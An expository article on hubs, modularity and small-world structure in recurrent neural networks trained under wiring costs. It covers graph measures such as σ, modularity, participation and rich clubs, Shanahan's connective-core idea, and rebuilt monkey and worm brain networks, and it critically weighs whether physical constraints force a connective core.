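# Hubs and small-world structure in neural networks trained under wiring costs

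## Wiring costs, hubs and the idea of a connective core

A spatially embedded neural network is an artificial neural network whose units have positions, so every connection between two units has a length. Most artificial networks store their connections as numbers in a table, with no positions or lengths. In a brain, connections take up space and use energy, and a long nerve fibre needs more of both than a short one. Some neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers train networks with a wiring cost that imitates these demands. They then compare the resulting pattern of connections with the pattern in cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain.

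Cortex is modular, meaning that its regions fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is also a small world, in which the neighbours of a region tend to be neighbours of each other and a few steps lead from almost any region to any other. It also has hubs, regions with unusually many or unusually central connections, which link up with one another. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2010) calls these interlinked hubs the brain's connective core and treats them as the counterpart of the "global workspace" in a well-known theory of consciousness. If brains have a connective core because it saves wire, an AI model trained without wiring costs may not have one.

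### How a recurrent network gets its wiring

The main experiments use recurrent neural networks. Each unit in a recurrent network holds one number, its activity, and updates it at every time step. To compute its next activity, a unit multiplies the current activity of each of the other units by a weight, adds up the results and any outside input, and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result within bounds. Because the units feed back into one another, the network's state depends on what happened earlier, which gives it a memory. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, give this as one reason such networks suit the study of memory and decision-making.

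Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, use a plain version. Apart from some random noise that they add during training, the rule is

h(t+1) = (1 − α) · h(t) + α · f( W · h(t) + V · u(t) + b )

h(t) is the list of all unit activities at step t, u(t) is the outside input, V holds the input weights, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function f is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. The number α sets how fast activity changes. At their value of 0.1, a unit keeps nine tenths of its old activity and takes one tenth from the new sum. W is the recurrent weight matrix, with a row and a column for every unit, so 100 units give 10,000 entries. The entry w_ij is the strength with which unit j drives unit i, and if it is negative, j inhibits i.

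Training sets these entries, so nobody specifies which units should connect to which. The researcher chooses a task and a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. In the task of Beyh and colleagues, the network receives a target stimulus and then three test stimuli, with delays between them, and must respond only to the one that matches the target. The weights start as small random numbers. After a batch of trials, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands of times.

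The finished matrix can be treated as a graph in which each unit is a node and each nonzero weight is an edge with a direction and a strength. Suppose six units have large weights only within the trio A, B, C, within the trio D, E, F, and between C and D. The graph then has two modules joined by a bridge, and all signals between the modules have to pass through C and D. Neuroscientists draw brains in the same way, with regions as nodes and fibre tracts as edges, so the same measures apply to both. The correspondence is imperfect because few trained weights are exactly zero, so the analyst must decide which ones count as connections, and because a unit need not represent a brain region. In the networks of Beyh and colleagues, each unit does represent one of 100 regions of the left hemisphere.

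A penalty changes which weights survive. With a penalty in place, training minimises a sum:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The regularisation strength λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against performance. A common choice, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, Σ |w_ij|. A wiring cost multiplies each absolute value by the connection's length d_ij before summing, which gives Σ |w_ij| · d_ij. For example, if two connections of weight 0.5 have lengths 1 and 4, each adds 0.5 to the L1 penalty, but they add 0.5 and 2 respectively to the wiring cost.

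The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, λ, whereas the wiring cost pulls with a force of λ · d_ij. A weight can settle at a nonzero value only where the task loss pulls equally hard in the other direction. For a connection four times as long to persist, shrinking its weight must therefore raise the task loss four times as steeply. The L1 network is the natural comparison because its penalty limits total connection weight without favouring short connections.

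Published penalties are more elaborate. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced the spatially embedded recurrent neural network, or seRNN, in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023). The penalties in this family go beyond general sparsity and can act on distance, communication or both (*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, 2024). The communication factor is communicability, which measures how easily two units exchange signals over all direct and indirect routes. Shakiba and colleagues write the combined penalty as λ‖W ⊙ D ⊙ C‖, which multiplies weights, distances and communicabilities entry by entry and measures the size of the result. Liu, Gan and Tegmark's brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) penalises connection length and also lets neurons swap places.

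The bioRNN, the network of Beyh and colleagues, instead uses a penalty that pushes the weights to follow the distances between regions of human cortex. The penalty is lowest when weights fall off with distance. Strictly speaking, it penalises departures from this spatial pattern, and Beyh and colleagues stress that it does not penalise long connections as such. This is a reason for care in citing the bioRNN as evidence about wiring costs.

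### Global workspace theory

The idea of a connective core grew out of a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. As Shanahan presents it, the brain runs many specialist processes in parallel, such as recognising a face or tying a shoelace. These processes compete, alone or in alliances, to influence a shared workspace. The workspace sends whatever wins to all the specialists at once, and the competition starts again. The theory equates conscious processing with what passes through the workspace, and unconscious processing with what stays inside the specialists. Baars modelled the theory on "blackboard" programs in artificial intelligence, in which separate modules communicate through a common store.

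### What Shanahan means by a connective core

Baars's theory describes an architecture but does not specify what wiring could implement it. Shanahan wanted an answer that would hold for any species. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, which later looked back at this work, he names network topology and neural dynamics as the two ingredients of that answer.

The book defines the connective core for a modular network. A node is a connector hub if many of the paths between modules run through it, and the core consists of the connector hubs and the connections that join them. Shanahan compares it to the major junctions of a road network together with the motorways between them. Where connections differ in strength, he also includes any node that a strong enough connection ties to a hub. *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (Shanahan, 2012) gives a stricter definition,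 in which the core is a small set of hubs that are "topologically central to the whole network and richly connected to each other". Almost any network with links among its connector hubs has a core of some sort under the book's definition, but the paper's definition excludes networks whose hubs are only sparsely linked to each other or are not central to the whole network.

A modular small-world network can lack a core on either definition. The book describes how to build one by sorting the nodes into dense clusters, then adding a few random connections between clusters. Short paths then link every pair of nodes, but Shanahan points out that there is no statistical reason for connector hubs to emerge. One of his own models, a set of coupled oscillators from 2010, had modular small-world wiring and no core.

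Brains do seem to have a connective core. Shanahan's book relies on Hagmann and colleagues (2008), who in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex* traced fibre tracts in the living human brain. Shanahan reads their map of 66 regions as showing six modules and 12 connector hubs, with the hubs lying along the midline of the cortex from front to rear. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues later described a connective core of five interconnected hubs in the pigeon.

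To explain what the core does, Shanahan's 2012 paper starts with a crow named Betty, who needed to get a bucket out of a tube, had only a straight piece of wire, and bent it into a hook. Shanahan argues that her brain had to combine two kinds of know-how it had never combined before, one about bending pliable things and one about fetching food with tools. He describes this as brain processes forming a new coalition. An animal that copes with unfamiliar situations needs coalitions that no one could have listed in advance. It also needs one coalition to prevail completely, if only briefly, because a body cannot move left and right at once.

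Connecting all the candidate processes directly to one another would take far too much wire, because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of processes. For 1,000 processes, it would take 499,500 connections, while linking each process to a small core takes little more than 1,000. A core therefore makes arbitrary combinations possible with a tolerable amount of wire, which connects Shanahan's idea about cognition to wiring cost.

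Shanahan gives the core three functions. First, it is "a locus of broadcast". The sight of the wire activates visual areas, which influence the core, and the core spreads that influence across the forebrain, where it activates processes relevant to wire (pushing it, picking it up, prodding with it). Each process responds or fails to respond on its own, without a central authority judging what is relevant. Second, the core lets two processes with no direct connection influence each other. Third, processes compete for its limited capacity. Shanahan hypothesizes that the winning coalition shuts the others out, rather than sharing the capacity with them, until it breaks up and another takes over. Brain-wide states then follow one another in series, although the processing behind each of them runs in parallel.

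Shanahan's hypothesis about the link to the workspace is that the brain contains a pronounced connective core able to spread the influence of any process or coalition, and that only one coalition at a time can take over that core. A wiring diagram bears directly on the first part. It can also show a bottleneck, but not whether coalitions take turns in it.

Shanahan holds that sophisticated animal cognition requires a connective core, but that having one does not guarantee sophistication. *Zen and the Art of Explaining the Mind*, a review of the book, is less enthusiastic about the whole programme. The reviewer argues that the workspace model would explain human abilities if someone showed that it generates them, but calls it "still just a promissory note".

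### The argument from wiring cost to AI

Near the end of the 2012 paper Shanahan remarks that the pressures behind this organisation may at first have had less to do with cleverness than with the space and energy that it takes to connect large numbers of neurons. Put that remark next to the training experiments and an argument suggests itself:

1. A cost on the length of connections makes trained networks modular and small-world.
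2. The same cost gives them hubs that connect to one another.
3. Such hubs amount to a connective core.
4. Networks trained without the cost lack a connective core.

Conclusion: physical constraints force a connective core, and AI models lack one because they lack the constraints.

Different researchers make different parts of this argument. Premise 1 is widely shared among modellers. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues claim it for seRNNs, Shakiba and colleagues repeat it, and *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) treats it as what researchers typically report when a model's wiring is constrained. That paper also gives the usual reason, which is that clusters with a few shortcuts keep paths short with little wiring.

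Fewer people assert premise 2. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues mention modular small-world networks but not hubs when they summarize their findings. Beyh and colleagues do claim that their network has preferentially interconnected hubs, but its penalty, as noted, is not a plain cost on length. Older theory also predicts hubs. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018), a review, holds that several hubs of varying size appear when economy of wiring is in balance with a competing constraint.

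Premise 3 relies on Shanahan and others who study brains. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks*, an analysis of human brain networks at rest and during mental tasks, also proposes the core as a possible substrate for theories of the global neuronal workspace. Beyh and colleagues interpret their hubs more modestly, as part of a scaffold that reconciles wiring costs with the demands of computation. Seeing a workspace in a trained network goes beyond what the modelling papers claim.

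Premise 4 has the least support. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints*, a conference abstract, makes the weaker claim that recurrent networks trained without resource constraints often develop biologically implausible connectivity, which could still include hubs. According to the 2018 review, networks in which nothing keeps wiring economical become star graphs, with a single hub at the centre. A star graph has no core in Shanahan's sense, because its one hub has no other hubs to connect to, but it does have a central node.

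None of the modellers clearly draws the conclusion about AI. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) reports only that a simplified artificial brain under physical constraints developed some characteristics of human ones. In Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), Jascha Achterberg goes a little further. He predicts that the brains of robots in the physical world will probably look more like ours, because robots have to process a stream of sensory information while steering a body towards a goal. His prediction is about machines with bodies and does not address what other AI systems lack.

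The conclusion could hold even if premise 1 were false, and premise 1 gives little support to premise 2, because modular small-world networks can do without connector hubs. To justify the word "force" in the conclusion, interconnected hubs must appear across many tasks, network sizes and penalty strengths, and to justify "because", there must be comparisons in which only the wiring cost differs. Premise 4 can only concern what training produces by itself, since a designer can put a workspace in by hand. Shanahan did this in 2006 in the controller of a simulated robot, where groups of artificial neurons competed for access to a shared network that broadcast the winning pattern back to all of them.

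## How small-world, modular and hub structure are measured

### From weights to a graph

Analysts commonly decide which trained weights count as connections by ranking the weights by absolute value and keeping the strongest 10% or 20%. A network of 100 units has 9,900 weights between different units, so a 10% threshold keeps 990 of them. The kept weights become 1s and the rest become 0s. For the many measures that ignore direction, two units count as connected if a connection remains in either direction.

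Thresholding the absolute weights to make a binary graph treats strong inhibitory and excitatory connections alike and erases differences in strength among the weights that survive. It also removes weak connections, which may matter more than their size suggests. *Small-World Brain Networks Revisited* (Bassett and Bullmore, 2016) reports that the strongest connection between areas of mammalian cortex has about a million times the weight of the weakest, and that weak connections tend to be long. A wiring cost should create the same pattern in a trained network, because it shrinks long connections the most. If so, a threshold removes mostly long connections, including some that join distant modules.

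Keeping a fixed percentage of the weights gives every network in a comparison the same density (the share of possible connections that exist), which matters because most of the measures below depend on density. But the percentage may not suit the network. If training has left only 5% of the weights with any real size, half of the connections kept by a 10% threshold are noise. One precaution is to repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds, as *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* does for brain scans. Another is to use versions of the measures that take the weights as they are. In these, a connection of weight w usually has length 1/w, so stronger connections count as shorter steps. The formulas below are for the simpler case of an undirected, unweighted graph.

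### Clustering, path length and σ

The degree k_i of node i is the number of edges it has. If e_i of the possible edges among its neighbours exist, its clustering coefficient is

c_i = 2e_i / ( k_i(k_i − 1) )

which is 1 if all the neighbours are connected to each other and 0 if none are. The network's clustering coefficient C is the mean of c_i over all nodes. The distance d_ij is the smallest number of edges on any route from i to j, and the path length L is its mean over all pairs of the n nodes:

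L = Σ d_ij / ( n(n − 1) ), summed over all i ≠ j

If a threshold cuts the graph into separate pieces, some pairs of nodes have no route between them and L becomes infinite. In *Beware of the Small-World Neuroscientist!*, Papo, Zanin and colleagues (2016) list the usual repairs: adding links, keeping only the largest piece, or switching to a related measure called efficiency. Each has a drawback. For example, added links may be spurious, and dropping the smaller pieces changes the size of the network.

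Neither C nor L means much alone, because both depend on how many nodes and edges there are. Small-worldness therefore compares each with its value in a random graph of the same size and density:

σ = ( C / C_rand ) / ( L / L_rand )

Humphries and Gurney (2008) used this ratio as a test in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, classifying a network as a small world if σ is greater than 1. A small world in the intended sense has much more clustering than a random graph and paths about as short.

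### Modularity

Modularity needs a division of the nodes into groups. Expert, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks*, describe it as the fraction of links that fall within groups minus the fraction that chance would put there. As a formula,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [ a_ij − k_i k_j / 2m ], summed over all pairs i, j in the same group

where m is the number of edges and a_ij is 1 if i and j are connected and 0 if not. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the null model. It gives the number of edges to expect between i and j if every node keeps its degree and the edges otherwise land at random.

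An algorithm then searches for the division with the highest Q, and studies report the highest value it finds. The search is approximate because there are far too many divisions to try them all, and quite different divisions can score almost equally well. The choice of division can also affect which nodes count as connector hubs, because the measure that identifies them is calculated from that division.

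### Hubs, connector hubs and rich clubs

The simplest definition of a hub is a node with a high degree. Some analysts instead use betweenness, the share of shortest paths that pass through a node. Calling the top 10% of nodes "hubs" guarantees that every network has some, even one whose nodes all have nearly the same degree. To show that training produced hubs, researchers therefore need to compare the network's whole degree distribution with that of a reference network.

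The participation coefficient describes where a node's edges go. If k_is is the number of edges from node i to nodes in module s, then

P_i = 1 − Σ ( k_is / k_i )², summed over all modules s

P_i is 0 when all of the node's edges stay in one module, and it approaches 1 when they spread evenly over many. A provincial hub has a high degree and a low P_i, so it is important only within its own module. A connector hub has a high degree and a high P_i. Analysts choose the cut-offs by convention. The degree requirement is necessary because a node with two edges, one to each of two modules, already has a P_i of 0.5.

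A network can have several connector hubs with no edges between them, so a rich club needs a separate measure. For a given degree k, take all the nodes whose degree exceeds k. Call their number N and the number of edges among them E. Then

φ(k) = 2E / ( N(N − 1) )

is the fraction of possible edges among these nodes that exist. Nodes with many edges will share some of them by chance, so the analyst divides by the mean value of φ(k) in randomised networks where every node has kept its degree:

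φ_norm(k) = φ(k) / φ_rand(k)

The standard way to produce randomised networks is to pick two edges at random, say a–b and c–d, replace them with a–d and c–b, and repeat many times. A rich club exists at k if φ_norm(k) exceeds 1 by more than the variation among the randomised networks. The formula doesn't require the members to belong to different modules, so provincial hubs packed into one module can form a rich club, though they would be a poor candidate for a connective core.

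### A worked example: two groups and a bridge

Take two groups of four nodes, with an edge between every pair inside each group and a single edge joining the groups. Each group has 6 edges, so the network has 13 in all.

Of the 13 edges, 12 fall within groups, a fraction of 0.923. The degrees in each group add up to 13 out of a total of 26, so the fraction expected by chance is (13/26)² = 0.25 within each group, or 0.5 for both. Q is therefore 0.923 − 0.5, or about 0.42, which is high because the maximum for two groups is 0.5.

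Six of the nodes have neighbours that are all connected to each other, so their clustering is 1. Each of the two bridging nodes has four neighbours, and only 3 of the 6 possible edges among those neighbours exist, so its clustering is 0.5. The mean clustering is 0.875. Of the 28 pairs of nodes, 13 are one step apart, 6 are two steps apart and 9 are three steps apart, so the mean path length is 52/28, or about 1.86.

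The bridging nodes each have three edges in their own group and one in the other, so each has a participation coefficient of 1 − (9/16 + 1/16) = 0.375. All other nodes have a coefficient of 0. Every route between the groups runs through this pair, and under Shanahan's looser definition the two nodes and the edge between them would count as a core. His stricter definition requires a set of hubs with rich connections to each other, so under that definition the graph is modular but has no core.

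In this example, only the two bridging nodes have a degree above 3, and they are connected, so the rich-club coefficient φ(3) is 1, the maximum. About 70% of all possible graphs with the same degrees also connect these two nodes, so the normalised coefficient, φ_norm, is about 1.4. This value is useless as evidence of a rich club because most randomised networks would have the same φ(3). A report of φ_norm above 1 needs a significance test and the number of nodes in the club.

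### A ring that passes the small-world test

Suppose 100 nodes form a ring and each is connected to its four nearest, two on either side. Of the 6 possible edges among a node's neighbours, 3 exist, so C is 0.5. The ring has no shortcuts, so a signal has to go round in steps of at most two places, and the mean path is 12.9. A random graph with the same number of nodes and edges has a clustering of about 4/99, or 0.04. Humphries and Gurney approximate its path length as ln n / ln k, which gives ln 100 / ln 4, or about 3.3.

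The ring's clustering is therefore about 12.4 times the random value, and its paths are 3.9 times as long. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a σ of about 3.2. The ring counts as a small world under the rule that σ must exceed 1, even though no short paths connect its distant nodes.

The flaw in σ is that it is a ratio, so enough clustering can offset any increase in path length. Bassett and Bullmore acknowledge that a σ above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a small world. *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks* (Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett, 2016) demonstrated this on artificial networks made of modules nested inside larger modules. These networks have long paths by design, but σ still classified the sparser ones as small worlds.

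The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, for years the textbook small world in biology, also has a σ of 3.2, according to Humphries and Gurney's calculation. Muldoon and colleagues found that the worm's network has very short paths but much less clustering than a lattice, which makes it close to the opposite of the ring even though the two have the same σ.

Two measures avoid the problem by comparing clustering with a lattice, where it is high, and path length with a random graph, where it is short. One is

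ω = L_rand / L − C / C_latt

which is near 0 for a small world, near −1 for a lattice and near 1 for a random graph. The other is the small-world propensity of Muldoon and colleagues:

φ_SW = 1 − √( (Δ_C² + Δ_L²) / 2 )

Δ_C = (C_latt − C) / (C_latt − C_rand)

Δ_L = (L − L_rand) / (L_latt − L_rand)

Δ_C measures how far clustering has fallen from the lattice value towards the random value, and Δ_L measures how far path length has risen from the random value towards the lattice value. For the ring, Δ_C is 0 and Δ_L is 1, so the propensity is 1 − √0.5, or 0.29. A fully random graph gets the same score because its Δ_C is 1 and its Δ_L is 0.

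| Measure | Clustering compared with | Path length compared with | Small world if | Score of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | random graph | random graph | above 1 | 3.2 |
| ω | lattice | random graph | near 0 | −0.74 |
| Small-world propensity | lattice and random graph | lattice and random graph | above 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.29 |

The alternatives also have weaknesses. *Neuronal Graphs*, a primer on networks of recorded neurons, warns that the range of ω depends on density and on the distribution of degrees. The propensity has no agreed cut-off for calling a network a small world. Muldoon and colleagues suggest 0.6 as a practical reference value, while Bassett and Bullmore give 0.4, even though the two papers share an author. Bassett and Bullmore report 0.574 for the macaque cortex, which is above their own cut-off but just below the other. Both papers recommend treating the propensity as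 a matter of degree.

### Other criticisms of σ, and the replies

σ also depends on size. Across 27 real networks, from dolphins to film actors, Humphries and Gurney found that it grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. A σ of 3 is therefore more impressive in a network of 100 units than in one of 10,000, and comparisons are safe only between networks of equal size. The definition of clustering matters as well. A network of relationships among students scored 1.34 with one common definition and 0.27 with another, so it both passed and failed. Humphries and Gurney were open about this. They wanted σ to serve mainly as a graded measure, and they tested scores between 1 and 3 against 1,000 random graphs before accepting them.

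When more sensitive tracing methods showed that well over half of the possible connections between areas of macaque cortex exist, some anatomists concluded that small-worldness was no longer relevant to cortex. Hilgetag and Goulas (2015) made this argument in *Is the brain really a small-world network?*, although Hilgetag had himself called the brain a small world 15 years earlier. In a graph this dense, nearly every area is one or two steps from every other, and an equally dense random graph looks much the same.

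Bassett and Bullmore reply that σ remains above 1 even then, at 1.21 for the macaque and 1.31 for the mouse. They add that a binary graph is unsuitable for connections whose weights vary so widely. Their σ values give this second point only modest support, since using the weights raises σ from 1.21 to 1.25 in the macaque but lowers it from 1.31 to 1.20 in the mouse. The propensity differs more between the two species, at 0.574 for the macaque and 0.800 for the mouse.

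σ depends on how many connections the threshold keeps. Bassett and Bullmore found that σ is highest when the graph contains only the strongest 20–30% of connections or fewer, and *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures* reports values well above 1 in a simulated brain network when fewer than 10% of connections remain. An analyst who keeps only the top 10% of a trained network's weights is therefore working in the range most likely to give a high σ.

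Hilgetag and Goulas describe a brain network that looked like a large world, in which some parts remain hard to reach from others, when it contained only the strong links. It became a small world when the weakest links were added. This can be reconciled with the previous observation if the strong links form tight local clusters, as they do in the ring, because clustering then raises σ while the paths stay long. A spatially trained network is a likely candidate for the same effect, so its C/C_rand and L/L_rand should be reported separately alongside any σ.

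Papo and colleagues object to using the random graph as a baseline. A clustering of 1.0 where chance predicts 0.5 and a clustering of 0.02 where chance predicts 0.01 both give a ratio of 2, but the second may be a random fluctuation. They recommend z-scores, which divide the difference from the random mean by the spread of the random values. They add that L can hardly vary in a small network, so σ there mostly reflects C. Much of the rest of their paper concerns brain imaging, where sensors pick up overlapping signals and links are statistical estimates. Artificial networks avoid those imaging problems because researchers can read the weights exactly, but thresholds, baselines and small network size still cause difficulties.

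A stricter test, which needs no random graph, is how mean distance grows with the network's width. In a small world it grows only with the logarithm of the width, whereas in a large world it grows in proportion to the width. Petermann and De Los Rios (2005), in *Spatial small-world networks*, started from a lattice in D dimensions and added shortcuts, with the probability of a shortcut of length l falling as l^(−α). They found that small-world behaviour appears only if α is below D + 1, or below 4 in three dimensions. When long links are rarer than that, a large enough network is a large world however many short links it has. Applying the test to trained networks would mean training them at several sizes, because distance growth can't be measured in a single network of 100 units.

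Even strong evidence that a network is small-world would not show that it is modular. Hilgetag and Goulas note that small-world networks may or may not have modules.

### What geometry produces without any groups or hubs

The ring also shows that a graph can have a high Q without having distinct groups. If the ring is divided into ten arcs of ten nodes, three edges cross each boundary, so 170 of the 200 edges fall within arcs, a fraction of 0.85. The fraction expected by chance is 0.1, which gives a Q of 0.75. That is far above the 0.42 of the graph with two real groups, even though the ring has no groups and shifting every boundary by three nodes gives exactly the same Q. Any graph with mostly short edges will also have a high Q when divided into compact regions, because most of each region's edges stay inside it.

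The participation coefficient P is misleading here, as Q is. The node at the end of an arc has two edges inside the arc and two outside, which gives it a P of 0.5. Its neighbour inside the arc has three inside and one outside, which gives 0.375, the same as the bridging nodes in the first example. If the cuts were moved, other nodes would get these scores. A node in a spatial network can therefore have a high P just because it lies near a border that the algorithm had to put somewhere.

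Expert and colleagues measured the effect in phone calls between 571 Belgian communes over six months. They generated random networks that kept only the number of customers in each commune and the way calls fall off with distance. These networks had a Q of 0.71, against 0.80 for the real calls. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the modularity came from size and distance alone. Expert and colleagues also caution that Q is meant for comparing divisions of the same graph, and that its absolute value means little. Studies of trained networks often compare Q between graphs, such as a spatially embedded network and an L1 network, so they need a null model for each.

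The usual null model keeps degrees but lets an edge of any length appear as easily as any other. Expert and colleagues replace it with

P_ij = N_i N_j f(d_ij)

where N_i stands for the importance of node i (its number of customers, or its degree) and d_ij is now the distance in space. They read f(d) off the data by dividing the total weight of all links at distance d by the sum of N_i N_j over all pairs at that distance. Modules then have to contain more connections than their sizes and distances predict. With the standard null model, the algorithm had divided Belgium into 18 compact regions. With the new one, it found two large communities that closely followed the border between Dutch and French speakers, and it put Brussels with the French speakers although the city lies within Flanders.

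The right null model depends on the claim. If the claim is that a wiring cost makes networks modular, modules made of short connections are the predicted effect, and correcting for distance would remove it. This effect is not very surprising, since a penalty on length is almost certain to produce it. If the claim is that training has created groups with their own functions, as in cortex, the modules must still be detectable after correcting for distance.

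The correction matters more for rich clubs, because the usual null model preserves only degree. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* places 100 units evenly in a box of 5 × 5 × 4. If each unit in such a box were connected only to its immediate neighbours along the three axes, the 18 interior units would have six edges each and the surface units fewer. The interior units would share 33 edges, while the degree-based estimate k_i k_j / 2m predicts about 12. The normalised rich-club coefficient would therefore be about 2.8, even though the grid has no long connections, because the best-connected units sit next to each other in the middle. A null model that also preserves distance would predict all 33 edges and bring the coefficient down to 1.

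## What saving wire predicts, and what hubs cost in real brains

A wiring cost discourages long connections, and a hub needs many connections, some of which are usually long. Saving wire therefore would not obviously produce hubs. A grid small enough to work out by hand shows that it does so only when something else rewards short paths.

### Nine nodes on a grid

Nine nodes on a 3 × 3 grid, spaced one unit apart, need at least eight links to connect them all. A chain that winds through the grid row by row uses 8 units of wire. So does a comb, in which the middle row forms a spine and each of its nodes also links to the nodes above and below it. A star, which links the central node directly to the other eight, needs 4 + 4√2, or about 9.66 units, because its four links to the corners each have length √2.

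These networks have no loops, so removing any link splits the nodes into two groups, and every path between the groups uses that link. Multiplying the two group sizes for each link and summing the results therefore gives the total distance between all pairs. In the comb, each of the six outer links separates one node from eight, and each of the two spine links separates three from six, so the total is 6 × 8 + 2 × 18 = 84. Dividing by the 36 pairs gives a mean path length of 2.33. The same method gives 120/36 = 3.33 for the chain and 64/36 = 1.78 for the star.

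| Network | Links | Wire | Mean path | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8 | 8 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Comb | 8 | 8 | 2.33 | 4 |
| Star | 8 | 9.66 | 1.78 | 8 |
| Every pair linked | 36 | 58.9 | 1 | 8 |

There are 192 ways to connect the nine nodes with 8 units of wire, and they all have the same wiring cost. The chain has no hub and is exactly as cheap as the comb, whose central node has four links. Only the mean path separates them, and even the slightest reward for short paths favours the comb. With such a reward, the total to minimise is

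E = μL + (1 − μ)W

where L is the mean path, W is the total wire, and μ is the weight on short paths. The star beats the comb when its gain in path length outweighs its extra wire:

μ(2.33 − 1.78) > (1 − μ)(9.66 − 8)

This gives μ > 0.749, so shortening the mean path by one step has to be worth about three units of wire. The best eight-link layout on this grid is the comb below that value and the star above it.

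If all links have the same weight, the L1 penalty is identical for the chain, the comb and the star. A wiring cost penalizes the star more than the other two, so replacing L1 with it discourages the largest hub. In a trained network, any pressure towards large hubs would have to come from a task that short paths help to solve, or from an extra term such as the communicability factor in the seRNN penalty.

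The last row of the table gives the comparison behind Shanahan's argument that a core saves wire. Linking every pair directly takes 58.9 units of wire, while the star keeps every pair within two steps with about a sixth as much. But the star uses more wire than the chain, so a hub is economical only if the network needs short paths.

### One hub or several

In *Small-worlds*, Mathias and Gopal minimised the same kind of total on a ring of 100 nodes, starting with each node linked to its four nearest neighbours. The positions and the number of links stayed fixed. They used simulated annealing, which moved links at random and kept the moves that lowered E. Early in the search it also kept some moves that raised E, so that it did not get stuck at the first fairly good solution. Because Mathias and Gopal divided L and W by reference values, their weights cannot be compared with the 0.749 from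 the grid.

When the only goal was to save wire, the links stayed local and the ring had no hubs. By the time the weight on short paths reached 0.0125, there were many small hubs, bunched together so that short links could join them. At 0.025, the links between hubs were longer and the hubs spread around the ring. The hubs then grew bigger and fewer until, at 0.85, a single node was linked to every other. Mathias and Gopal explain that short paths require hubs, while the need to save wire limits how far each hub can reach. When links to the farthest nodes would take too much wire, a large hub breaks up into smaller, linked hubs.

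This is good theoretical support for premise 2, that a wiring cost gives networks interconnected hubs. On the ring, the wiring cost turns one universal hub into several that connect to each other, but only in a middle range of weightings, and only because path length is part of the total.

The search also put no limit on the number of links a node could have. *Multiple Scales in Small-World Graphs* points out that a universal hub shortens paths with very few extra links but becomes overcrowded, as large airports do. A brain region has limited surface for fibres to reach, so some cap on degree is realistic, and it would rule out the universal hub even without a wiring cost.

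Short paths don't require hubs either. In the lattices with added shortcuts described earlier, Petermann and De Los Rios chose one end of each shortcut at random, so no node was favoured. They compared rings of 10,000 nodes with the same total shortcut length. Networks with many short shortcuts and a few long ones had shorter mean paths than networks in which all lengths were equally common, but the few long links carried heavy traffic. In two-dimensional lattices, removing the busiest 10% of shortcuts raised the mean distance by 5% when all lengths were equally common, but by 37% when long ones were rarest. A network under pressure to keep both wire and paths short can therefore rely on a few busy links instead of a few busy nodes.

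### Rebuilding a monkey's cortex and a worm

Saving wire explains modules more easily than hubs. In *Less is More*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2020) simulated 50,000 neurons in 100 separate squares, initially connected at random. Replacing most connections between squares with connections inside them cut the total wiring by orders of magnitude. It also lowered the firing rate, so the network took less energy to run as well as to build. The neurons were already grouped into squares, so the simulation shows that modules save wire, but not that a wiring cost creates groups where none existed. Connections were random both within and between squares, so the model also gives no reason to expect hubs.

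Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off between wiring length and path length in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*. They kept the real positions of 103 areas of macaque cortex and of 276 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, removed the connections, and used simulated annealing to place the same number of connections so as to minimise a weighted sum of the two lengths. They repeated the search from 50 random starting points at each weighting and counted a node as a hub if its degree was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

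Minimizing wire alone produced no hubs in either network. The rebuilt macaque network used 53.5% as much wire as the real one, and the rebuilt worm network used 1.25% as much. Minimizing path length alone gave the worm's sparse network a single hub linked to every other neuron, but gave the macaque network none. The macaque network is so dense that even a random arrangement puts every pair of areas within two steps, so a hub can hardly shorten the paths. The same should hold for a recurrent network in which nearly every pair of units keeps some connection, unless weak connections count as long ones.

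At intermediate weightings, Chen and colleagues first found one hub near the geographical centre. In the macaque this was usually the primary auditory area, a poor match because that area has only two connections in the real cortex data. When wire counted for more, several regional hubs replaced the single one. With a weight of around 0.9 on wire, four areas often became hubs, and two of them, V5/MT and area 46, are among the six hubs of the real network. Four areas picked at random would include two or more of those six less than 2% of the time, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But they found it by trying many weightings, and the other four real hubs were missing.

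The results for the worm were weaker. Chen and colleagues list fourteen neurons that became hubs at one weighting or another, and none of them is among the four real hubs. One real hub did become a hub in the rebuilt networks, but only in 24% of the runs at one weighting. The model's hubs lay close to the real ones, but 166 of the 276 neurons are in the worm's tiny head, where all neurons are close together. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons in the head by their distance from the real hubs, and most of the model's hubs were among the closest.

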